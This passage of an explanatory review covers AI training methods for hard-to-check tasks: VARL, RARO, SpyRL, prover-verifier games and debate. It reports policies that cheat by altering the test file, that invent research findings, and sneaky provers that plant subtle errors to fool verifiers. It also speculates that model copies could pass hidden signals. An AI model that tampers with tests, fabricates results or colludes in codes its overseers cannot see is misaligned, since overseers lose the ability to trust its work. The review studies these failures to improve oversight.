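The third test used Countdown-Code, where the policy writes a solution to a number puzzle and can cheat by altering the file that tests it. Under RLVR, the policy soon learned to alter the tests, and the cheating rate stayed above 96% even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

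This worked even though 10% of the demonstrations, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini, also cheated. An ideal discriminator that looked only at whether an output cheats would estimate

D = h / (h + m)

where h is the share of demonstrations of that kind and m is the share of the policy's passing outputs. If the policy cheated in 60% of its passing outputs, cheating would earn 0.1 / 0.7, or 0.14, and an honest solution would earn 0.9 / 1.3, or 0.69. Cheating pays less as it becomes more common. In the actual run, it rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing. The protection depends on most of the demonstrations being honest.

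The discriminator alone did not meaningfully improve accuracy on Countdown-Code either, which seems to conflict with the results from RARO and from Bou and colleagues. For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues suggest that examples show the size of an edit clearly but its correctness only implicitly. Differences in training probably matter too. Their Countdown-Code runs lasted about 117 steps and used a discriminator the same size as the policy. Bou and colleagues used a judge 19 times the policy's size on a version of the same task, and their policy overtook RLVR only after about 4,000 steps.

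### Answers better than the expert's

RARO instructs the critic to identify which of two mathematical answers is correct, but rewards it for picking the expert's. If the policy's answer was clearly better than the expert's, the critic might pick it at first. The critic would earn 0 for that choice, and further training would teach it to pick the worse answer if being worse reliably distinguished the expert's answer from the policy's.

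Suppose the experts get 10% of problems wrong and the policy gets them all right. Whenever only one of the two answers is right, the wrong one is the expert's, so a critic that learned this would win every such comparison. The policy could avoid these losses by making mistakes as often as the experts do, and at equilibrium it would match their errors as well as their successes.

Li and colleagues also note in their analysis of SPIN that a model's answer is sometimes as good as the expert's or better. Treating the expert's answer as the winner then gives a misleading signal. They propose a version of SPIN that keeps rewards within fixed limits, which should reduce the damage from such comparisons, but it still trains the model toward the expert's answers.

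None of RARO's experiments tested this limit. The expert answers to the puzzles and mathematics problems were supposed to be correct, and the policy's poems were well below the poets' standard. When a policy is much worse than its experts, becoming more like them usually improves it. Choosing better examples also gives the policy a higher standard to match. For example, Damani and colleagues trained on stories that Reddit users had rated highly.

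A correctness check could help a model learn to solve problems the experts can't. VARL would reward a correct solution even if no demonstrator had solved the problem, provided the solution looked like human work. But an unusually elegant solution could earn less reward because it differs from the examples.

The grant abstracts show how an answer's resemblance to an expert's can differ from its quality. The policy wrote each abstract from only the title of a real proposal to the US National Institutes of Health. Biomedical researchers then tried to tell which of the two abstracts, the real one or the policy's, was generated. They mistook the real abstract for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 27% when Claude Opus 5 wrote the generated abstract.

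As training progressed, the abstracts began to include hypotheses based on "purported preliminary findings". The policy had no findings to report, so it must have invented them. Preliminary findings are valuable in a real proposal because somebody did the experiments, but in this game the policy can earn the reward with invented ones that sound plausible. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy and the judge real results.

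## Finding the player with missing information (SpyRL)

Unlike RARO, which needs a collection of expert answers to imitate, SpyRL (self-play reinforcement learning) needs only source material, such as government reports or story prompts. The training program gives five copies of a model the same task but hides part of the source from one of them, the spy. All five write a summary or a story, then vote on which copy was the spy. Because the program chose the spy, it can check every vote exactly.

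Wang and colleagues released SpyRL in July 2026 and presented it at COLM, a conference on language models. They based it on *Who Is the Spy?*, a party game. *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version to train models to interpret images, and gave the spy a blank picture.

### Hiding a known fact

Other methods also create checkable rewards by hiding something the trainer knows. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) removed reasoning steps from textbook answers, proofs and programs, and asked a model to pick the missing steps from a list of plausible alternatives. This produced over 700,000 checkable tasks from text that RLVR normally can't use. A 4-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on existing tasks gained 2.27 percentage points across 15 benchmarks when the new tasks were added to its training, and lost 0.79 points when it continued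 without them. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to formulas in mathematical solutions.

These exercises reward a model for recovering the hidden text, which can teach reasoning but doesn't reward good writing. In SpyRL, the players do the full writing task, and what's hidden is which player had the damaged source.

### One round

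1. The program picks a source and chooses a spy at random. The other four players, the civilians, receive the whole source. The spy's copy has one continuous stretch missing, which is 20% of a report or story prompt and 40% of a mathematical text.
2. Each player does the task. With a mathematical text, the task is to write a problem based on it and solve it.
3. The players read all five outputs, and each votes for a suspect or abstains.
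4. A correct vote earns the voter 1 and any other vote earns 0. The writers' rewards depend on how many votes each of them received.

The writers' rewards are

spy's reward = −β × (m_spy − m̄)

civilian's reward = (β / 4) × (m_spy − m̄) − λ × (m_civilian − m̄)

Here m is the number of votes a player received, and m̄ is the average number per civilian. The weight β sets the strength of the contest between the spy and the civilians, and λ sets how much a civilian loses for receiving more votes than the civilian average.

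Suppose both weights are 1, the spy gets three votes and one civilian gets two. The civilians' average is 0.5.

| Player | Votes | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −(3 − 0.5) | −2.5 |
| Suspected civilian | 2 | 2.5/4 − (2 − 0.5) | −0.875 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 2.5/4 − (0 − 0.5) | 1.125 |

The five rewards add up to zero. The suspected civilian loses even though it had the whole source and the spy got the most votes, so civilians also compete with one another.

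Spies usually do worse because of their handicap. To allow for this, the program subtracts from each player's reward a running average of past rewards for that player's role. If spies have averaged −2 and civilians 0.5, the spy's advantage in this round is −0.5, the suspected civilian's is −1.375 and the other civilians' are +0.625 each. The voters' advantages come from GRPO's usual formula, which gives the three correct votes +0.82 each and the two wrong votes −1.22 each.

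Counting votes gives writers more detailed feedback than a win or loss. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that training on wins alone did not reliably make models better at hidden-role games, even short ones.

### Why writers and voters take turns

At first, the voters are poor at spotting the spy, so their votes give the writers misleading rewards. Training on those rewards can make the writing worse, which gives the voters less useful examples to learn from. SpyRL therefore trains one skill at a time and keeps the other fixed.

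Under the published settings, the voters train until about 90% of their votes are correct (random guessing would get 20%) and no more than 10% are abstentions. Training then switches to the writers, and switches back when the voters' error rate reaches 40% or half of them abstain. Each stage lasts at least five updates. Switching avoids wasted training, because every voter's advantage is zero when all five votes are correct.

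Wang and colleagues also tested training both at once on mathematics. This lowered Qwen3-4B's average accuracy across five benchmarks from 42.4% to 35.3%, whereas alternating training raised it from 42.4% to 50.8%.

### Results on summaries and stories

The researchers trained separate models for summaries, stories and mathematics. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries and stories with the untrained model's, with each pair presented in both orders. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

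| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, average win rate on five benchmarks | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| Stories, win rate on WritingPrompts | 81.3% | 76.5% |
| Stories, win rate on WritingBench | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| ROUGE-L on government reports, before and after | 30.2 → 36.7 | 29.0 → 34.1 |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. It is a crude measure of quality, but it does not depend on GPT-4o's judgments. The trained models also won most summary comparisons under a second judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash, with average win rates of 79.8% and 76.1%.

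SpyRL did much better than two other self-play methods, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, which won between 46.5% and 58.1% of story comparisons with the untrained models. Both methods were designed for problems with checkable answers, so they are weak competitors on open-ended tasks.

The best evidence on stories is a human evaluation in which ten PhD students ranked stories for 400 prompts, half from each benchmark, without knowing which of four models had written them. They ranked SpyRL's story above the untrained Qwen3-4B's 80.0% of the time on WritingPrompts and 85.0% on WritingBench, margins far too large to be sampling error. Only one person seems to have judged each prompt, since each student handled 40, so the results don't show how often readers would agree.

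Wang and colleagues also compared SpyRL with models trained on a judge's rubric-based scores. When GPT-4o supplied the scores, SpyRL won 48.9% of comparisons on WritingPrompts and 48.2% on WritingBench, so the two were about even. SpyRL was slightly ahead on novelty and emotion but behind on coherence and consistency. GPT-4o also judged this comparison, which probably favored the model trained on GPT-4o's scores. Scoring with GPT-4o cost about $900. SpyRL avoids this expense but has to generate its own votes.

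The improvements did not always carry over to other tasks. Training on summaries improved the model's stories, which won 59.1% of comparisons with the untrained model's, and training on stories slightly improved its summaries. But training on mathematics made the model worse at both, winning only 40.9% of comparisons for stories and between 41.7% and 45.6% for summaries. The model seems to learn skills suited to the material used in the game, rather than a general ability to write well.

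### A checked vote and an unchecked story

SpyRL's central claim is that it turns writing quality into something a program can verify. This is true of the voters' reward, since the program knows who the spy was. The writers' reward is based on other players' suspicion, which may not reflect the quality of the writing. A comment in the published algorithm describes the writers' rewards as "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors".

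The voters are also instructed to look for specific flaws in a story, including a mismatch with the prompt but also shallowness, weak narrative craft and low creativity. The SpyRL team writes on its model card for the story-writing model that training used no language-model judge. In practice, a voter with these instructions is a language-model judge with a rubric, although training rewards it for finding the spy.

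Five voters offer limited protection against bias because they are copies of one model, and the published voting prompt for stories gives them all the same material, including the complete story prompt. Counting several votes reduces random error, but if the model mistakes plain prose for a sign of missing information, all five votes are likely to reflect that mistake.

To test whether suspicion is related to output quality, Wang and colleagues ran 100 games on stories and 100 on summaries. GPT-4o ranked the five outputs in each game from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table shows players' average rank by the number of votes they received. The vote counts go up to eight, so this test must have collected more than one vote per player.

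| Votes received | Average rank, stories | Average rank, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.53 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 3.14 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 3.70 | 4.40 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 4.75 |
| 7 | 4.38 | 4.50 |
| 8 | 4.80 | 5.00 |

Players with more votes generally had worse ranks, though for stories the number of votes made little difference between two and six.

However, these averages include the spy, whose damaged source probably led to both worse writing and more votes. Suppose the spy always ranked last and the votes had nothing to do with quality among the civilians. The civilians' average rank would then be 2.5, almost exactly the average for players with no votes. Players with more votes would have worse average ranks simply because more of them were spies. The test can't show whether votes identify the better of two writers who both had the whole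 source, which is what a model needs to learn to write better. Repeating the analysis with only the civilians would help show whether they do.

The test also depends on GPT-4o's judgement of quality, which Wang and colleagues checked against the students' rankings. When GPT-4o rated SpyRL's story better overall, the students agreed 91.0% of the time. When the students preferred SpyRL's story, GPT-4o did too in 93.8% of cases. But the students preferred SpyRL's story in roughly 80% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose SpyRL would have scored about 80% on the first measure and 100% on the second. At that rate, the reported figures imply that GPT-4o also chose SpyRL's story in more than a third of the cases where the students preferred the other one.

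Other studies also suggest caution about automatic judges of creative writing. In *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), the best off-the-shelf judge tested agreed with people on 73% of pairs of Reddit stories. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that language-model judges matched people's subjective writing preferences 53.9% of the time on average, barely better than chance. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no correlation between human and model ratings of how surprising a story was. GPT-4o in particular agreed with people less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), and it tended to score model-written texts higher than human-written ones. That bias matters less here because a model wrote every text in SpyRL's tests.

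The human rankings show that SpyRL's stories improved, regardless of GPT-4o's faults. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the hidden information and how much from asking voters to look for shallow or unoriginal stories. Telling voters only to find the player with the damaged prompt would help separate the two effects.

### Using the whole source

Hiding part of the source from the spy gives civilians a reason to use all of it. If the spy's copy of a report lacks the section on costs, the spy's summary will probably omit costs or guess at them. A civilian that omits costs or invents a figure will therefore look like the spy. Civilians don't know which section the spy is missing, so their safest strategy is to cover the whole report accurately.

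The game gives no such reason to make a story interesting. If all five players write dull stories and the four civilians' stories fit every detail of the prompt, dullness doesn't help identify the spy, so a perfect voter would ignore it. Making a civilian's story more moving or original wouldn't reduce that civilian's chance of getting a vote. Dullness matters only if missing information tends to make stories duller, for example because the spy writes vaguely to hide the gaps in its information.

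Voters are instructed to penalize dull stories, but their reward could teach them not to. If a voter keeps accusing civilians who wrote dull but accurate stories, it loses reward and learns to look for other clues. As voters get better at finding the spy, they could therefore become worse at judging a story's overall quality.

The clues are also small for stories. The published training script appears to limit story prompts to 128 tokens, so the fifth hidden from the spy would be at most about 26 tokens. However, the instructions tell the players that the spy saw no prompt at all, which would be a much larger handicap.

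There is evidence that models are better at detecting shared information than at judging quality. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, asked GPT-4o-mini either whether two responses came from the same source or which one was better. They used ten tasks in translation, summarization and peer review, with some responses written in good faith and others deliberately distorted or lazy. The source question clearly separated the two groups in all ten tasks. The quality question did so in four, or nine when the judge also had reference material. For peer reviews, the judge without references preferred the distorted or lazy responses.

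Robertson and Koyejo treat their measure as a test of how much information a response preserves, not of its overall quality. They also describe an attack they did not test, in which a model adds as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not. SpyRL's civilians have a similar incentive. A summary with one number from every section shows that its writer had the whole report, but a reader may want only the main finding.

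### Secret signals between copies

Civilians might also learn to signal that they have the whole source. A fixed signal, such as starting every civilian's summary with the same phrase, would not work for long. The spy could learn to use it too, since it is a copy of the same model and gets more reward when it avoids votes.

A signal based on the hidden text would be harder to fake. For example, civilians could start each sentence of a summary with the first letter of the matching section of the report. A spy missing a section would not know which letter to use. Voters with access to the report could check the pattern and earn more reward by finding the spy. Civilians would also gain, because votes would move from them to the spy.

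The zero-sum payoffs do not prevent this kind of collusion, because they cover only the writers. The four civilians share an interest in exposing the spy, and the voters are rewarded separately. The copies would not need to agree on a code in advance. If a pattern happened to help voters identify the spy, training could reinforce both writing it and looking for it. Alternating between writers and voters might slow this, but each side could still adapt to what the other had learned.

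Wang and colleagues report no test for such signals. The human rankings make a crude code unlikely, at least in the stories, because readers would probably have disliked its effects, but a subtle code could coexist with good writing. Researchers could look for one by having a different model paraphrase every output before the vote. This would keep the content but disrupt patterns in the wording, so a large drop in the voters' accuracy would suggest they had relied on a code. Paraphrasing would not remove unnecessary details that the summaries took from the source, so people would also have to judge whether the summaries were useful.

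## Writing solutions a weaker verifier can check (prover-verifier games)

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model called the *prover* learns to write solutions that a much weaker model, the *verifier*, can check. Unlike SpyRL's voters, the verifier can learn from whether each solution is correct, because the trainer has the answers to the training problems.

Like RLVR, the game uses known answers, but it also aims for *legibility*, meaning that a less capable reader can follow a solution well enough to notice if it is wrong. Legibility would matter most if models could solve problems that the people checking their work could not.

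### A prover that always argues for "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game. The idea comes from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. A good verifier is *complete*, meaning some prover can convince it of every true claim, and *sound*, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one.

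The 2021 game had a single prover, which always argued for "yes", and a verifier, which earned reward for answering correctly. The two therefore cooperated when the true answer was yes and competed when it was no. In one test, each image was a grid of red and blue squares containing a plus sign in one color, and the prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover for where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier learned to look there and decide for itself whether the plus was blue.

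Anil and colleagues also worked out whether the prover or the verifier should choose a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can exploit any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing, it can choose to always output that problem's answer, and it learns nothing about checking. When the verifier chooses first, without seeing the problem, every equilibrium gives a complete and sound verifier. This is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds optimally.

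To test the trained verifiers, the researchers froze them and kept training provers to fool them. The verifier from the game rejected at least 99% of false claims. A verifier trained with a prover that only ever argued for the truth rejected none. (The paper's tables call this figure precision, but its captions call it specificity, which fits better because both verifiers accepted every true claim.)

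### Helpful and sneaky roles

OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Both players came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. The problems were grade-school math from GSM8K, plus 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. OpenAI trained the prover on half of them and the verifier on the other half.

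The prover played two roles, depending on its instructions. In the *helpful* role it had to write a correct and convincing solution. In the *sneaky* role it had to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer, without pointing it out. A program compared each final answer with the known one. Each round worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected solutions to the verifier's problems, half correct and half wrong. In the first round, all of them came from the starting model. In later rounds, some came from the provers of earlier rounds.
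2. The verifier trained on pairs of solutions, learning to give the correct one a higher score.
3. The prover wrote batches of solutions in each role. The verifier scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the prover.
4. In the main run, the round ended when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones. Both models then went back to their starting weights, and only the collection of solutions carried over.

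For a correct solution z⁺ and a wrong solution z⁻, the verifier's training reduced

loss = −log σ(V(z⁺) − V(z⁻))

where V is the verifier's score and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A small extra term kept the scores centered on zero.

The prover's reward depended on S, the amount by which a solution's score exceeded the average for its batch.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
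|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an above-average score | +S | −S |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | −S | +S |
| Any solution with a score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that scored 0.8 above average earned 0.8, and a wrong one with the same score lost 0.8. A correct solution that scored below average lost 1, more than the wrong one lost. The researchers chose this rule to prioritize being convincing over being correct, although they assume the opposite in their mathematical argument.

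They also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave the verifier's score to solutions that fitted the role and −2 to all others. It worked less well than the main reward. The two roles seemed to develop different styles, and throughout training a very small classifier could identify which role had written a solution. A verifier could then do well by detecting the sneaky style instead of finding the mistake. With the main reward, the classifier could identify the role in the first round, but its accuracy was close to chance by the last.

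### How the verifier improved

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the project, shows how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and the father 75. The arithmetic here is right, so a reader has to compare the solution with the question to find the mistake.

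An error that fooled the verifier in one round became training data for the next, so the sneaky prover had to find a new one, which took more and more training steps. The slowdown might have been a side effect of the sneaky prover sharing its weights with the helpful prover, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers purely to attack each round's verifier. These attacks generally took longer against later verifiers too. After the first round, no attack on a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4 (the fifth and last, counting from 0).

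The size gap between the prover and the verifier could be neither too large nor too small. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, it was so weak that training became unstable. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with several sentences about defining "useful concepts" and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A verifier that can solve the problem alone also depends little on readable steps.

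### Forty-five seconds per solution

For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions from the different models, allowing 45 seconds per solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained heavily for correctness as on less optimized ones. People also took longer, and their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

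People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, but no easier, and many more of them were correct. The game therefore prevented most of the loss of legibility caused by training for correctness.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. People's accuracy in judging them fell over the rounds, which would suggest that errors a small model struggles to detect are also hard for people to detect. But this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected it. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning can't, because practice would have made people more accurate.

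### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss called the *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Together, these results would mean that the starting model scored about 40%.

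Part of the tax may come from how OpenAI set up the game. The prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier read, so it could not explore a problem messily and then explain the result clearly. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared weights, and the helpful role's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. They proposed replacing the single prover with two models, one to find the answer and another to turn the working into a readable solution.

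### Leaving the solver alone

Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, released such a system in February 2026. They first train a *solver* only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the *translator*, rewrites the solver's working for the verifier. The translator must keep the solver's answer when its role is faithful. When its role is sneaky, it sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

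The verifier still learns to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The translator's reward depends on v′, the number of standard deviations by which the verifier's score for a translation is above or below its group's average.

| Translation | Faithful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the role's rule about the answer | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps to the rule, score at or below average | −2 | −2 |
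| Keeps to the rule, score above average | +v′ if the solver was right, −v′ if it was wrong | +v′ |

Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold: the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every correct translation, and the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer. The proof assumes ideal players, which training can only approximate. It also defines correctness by the final answer alone, so a verifier that ignored the steps and solved each problem itself would satisfy the conditions. The theorem therefore does not guarantee readable steps, which depend on the verifier being too weak to judge answers without them.

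The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as the verifier. These are the accuracies on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, but the design nearly guarantees this. The translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time. The ordinary game kept only about a quarter of the solver's improvement, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment, so it may be an unusually weak baseline. Kim and Lee say its prover might have done better with room to reason before writing its solution.

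It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test human readers, and they give no figures for how often the verifier judged translations correctly. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. The sneaky translator also needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

One of their examples shows how shorter solutions can be harder to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives 42 for the first day and 126 for the second, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps but answers 126. Both solutions omit the addition that would show which answer is right, so the working doesn't help in choosing between them.

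The faithful translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers clearly, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. The negative sign in the reward is meant to discourage the translator from making these answers too persuasive. But in a group of four translations, the number used in the experiment, v′ cannot exceed about 1.7. The penalty for an above-average score is therefore always smaller than the 2-point penalty for a below-average one, so the reward still encourages the translator to make wrong answers somewhat convincing.

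### What the sneaky player contributes

Without a sneaky player, the verifier would train only on the mistakes a prover happens to make. These become rarer as the prover improves, and they aren't aimed at the verifier's weaknesses. The sneaky player supplies persuasive errors for as long as it can find them. The 2021 experiments showed the benefit most clearly, because the verifier trained without an adversary accepted every false claim.

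Kirchner and colleagues tested a version without roles, in which the prover earned the verifier's score whether or not its answer was right. Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, so this version deliberately used reward hacking to produce errors. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit in the same way, but not always in other ways. People's accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly. That result comes from the flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that the separate roles made solutions easier for people to check.

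Later work supports the value of an adversary. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trained a verifier to judge individual steps of a solution. Its opponent rewrites a correct step. The opponent earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches the error, and −1 if the new step is still correct. On a problem about dice, the opponent at first miscounted the odd faces and later learned to use an unweighted average of probabilities where a weighted one was needed.

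The researchers then used the verifier's judgements to train a 12-billion-parameter model. It scored 86.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer and 83.0% with the strongest rival step-by-step verifier. The verifier also helped other models choose between possible steps. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over the same rival, although a simple average of its published scores gives about 2.3.

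Making the opponent larger helped more than making the verifier larger, perhaps because a larger opponent produces a wider range of errors. The trained verifier still missed cases where a solution used a theorem whose conditions did not hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their opponent had trouble producing such errors. A verifier trained this way can miss kinds of mistakes that its opponent never learned to make.

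A trained verifier can give only limited assurance. OpenAI's verifiers resisted particular attacks for a certain number of steps, and a different or longer attack might have succeeded. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts trained verifiers with systems in which researchers write the verifier's checks by hand and run them on every answer the model gives in use. These hand-written verifiers have to be sound against every possible prover.

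### Known answers and human readers

The game needs known answers to label solutions for the verifier and to confirm that the sneaky prover's solutions are wrong. Tasks such as writing an essay or planning a trip rarely have such answers, which is one reason to consider debate, where the judge is not trained on known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write legible solutions in subjects without them. They trained on only one dataset, so they could not test this.

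The game also relies on a small verifier as a stand-in for people. OpenAI's main human experiment supports this for short, standardized school problems, but people and small models may need different things from solutions to harder problems. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the first parts of 12 larger models' reasoning and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. The more accurate larger models tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh in usefulness.

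None of these models had trained in a prover-verifier game, and continuing a line of reasoning is a different task from checking it. But the reasoning that helped small models most was often long and repetitive. Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, three of the four most useful models, averaged roughly 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per problem. A small model can easily process that much text, but a person could not read it in 45 seconds.

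## Debating before a weaker judge (Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment)

In a debate, one model gives an answer, an opponent argues against it, and a judge who may be weaker than both decides who wins. Unlike a prover-verifier game, debate doesn't require known answers, but it helps only if the opponent's arguments make the judge harder to fool. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first evidence that training a model through debate reduces reward hacking.

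### Why refuting a lie might be easier

Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that a debate can be short even when the full reasoning behind an answer is enormous, because the opponent only has to follow it to the point where it goes wrong. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them all, but can add and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, which determines how many are in the upper half. If her total is false, the figure for at least one half is also false, so her opponent, Bob, picks that half and Alice divides it again. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge tests it. If Alice told the truth from the start, Bob never has a false half to pick. In theory, perfectly played debates let a judge who can only do quick calculations settle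 any problem a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. The researchers tested only a simple game about images of handwritten digits. When two debaters chose which six pixels a classifier saw, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The argument assumes that Bob can find the false half. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debates between people, mostly on physics questions that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes as simple but counterintuitive. Their post, available in audio as BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, reports that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which of a hundred steps is at fault, and to the judge this looks the same as having no objection. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving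 and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address this problem of *obfuscated arguments*. One player breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of finding the false one. The first player must then show that an estimate is wrong. The method's guarantee holds only if small changes in the estimates would not change the conclusion. The same three researchers had earlier reduced the work an honest debater must do. The 2018 theory allowed an honest debater an exponential number of steps, but in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* a polynomial number is enough, even against an opponent who can take exponentially many.

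### From better verdicts to better answers

Early experiments mostly tested whether a debate helps a judge choose between two given answers. Many used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy on these questions.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters can make the judge more accurate. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model read a story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that they quoted. The debaters learned from pairs of speeches, using a form of DPO, to raise the judge's confidence in their side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, but there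 was no such trend in *consultancy*, where a model learns to persuade the judge without an opponent.

Part of the benefit probably came from the quotations, since the judge couldn't read the story. The researchers also assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment could show that judges reached better verdicts but not that the model learned to give better answers.

### One model as solver and critic

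In DeepMind's experiment, the policy chose its own answer and the judge could see the whole problem. The problems resembled those in AIME, a mathematics competition. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the policy soon passed that level.

A round works as follows:

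1. As *solver*, the policy reasons in private, then writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. As *critic*, the same policy reads the problem and the written solution. It also reasons in private, then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
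4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favor. The critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favor the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The payoffs add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum apart from penalties for breaking format rules or exceeding the word limit. Each update trains both roles. For every problem, the program picks one turn at random and samples several versions of it, keeping any earlier turns fixed, so it can compare several critiques of the same solution.

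The researchers again used the known answers only to measure accuracy. Once training ends, they keep the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. In their commentary on the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic may even lie, as long as its presence leads the solver to give better answers.

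### A slightly higher peak and a longer plateau

The researchers compared debate with training on the judge's votes without a critic, and with RLVR, which used the known answers. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers (RLVR) | 77.3% |

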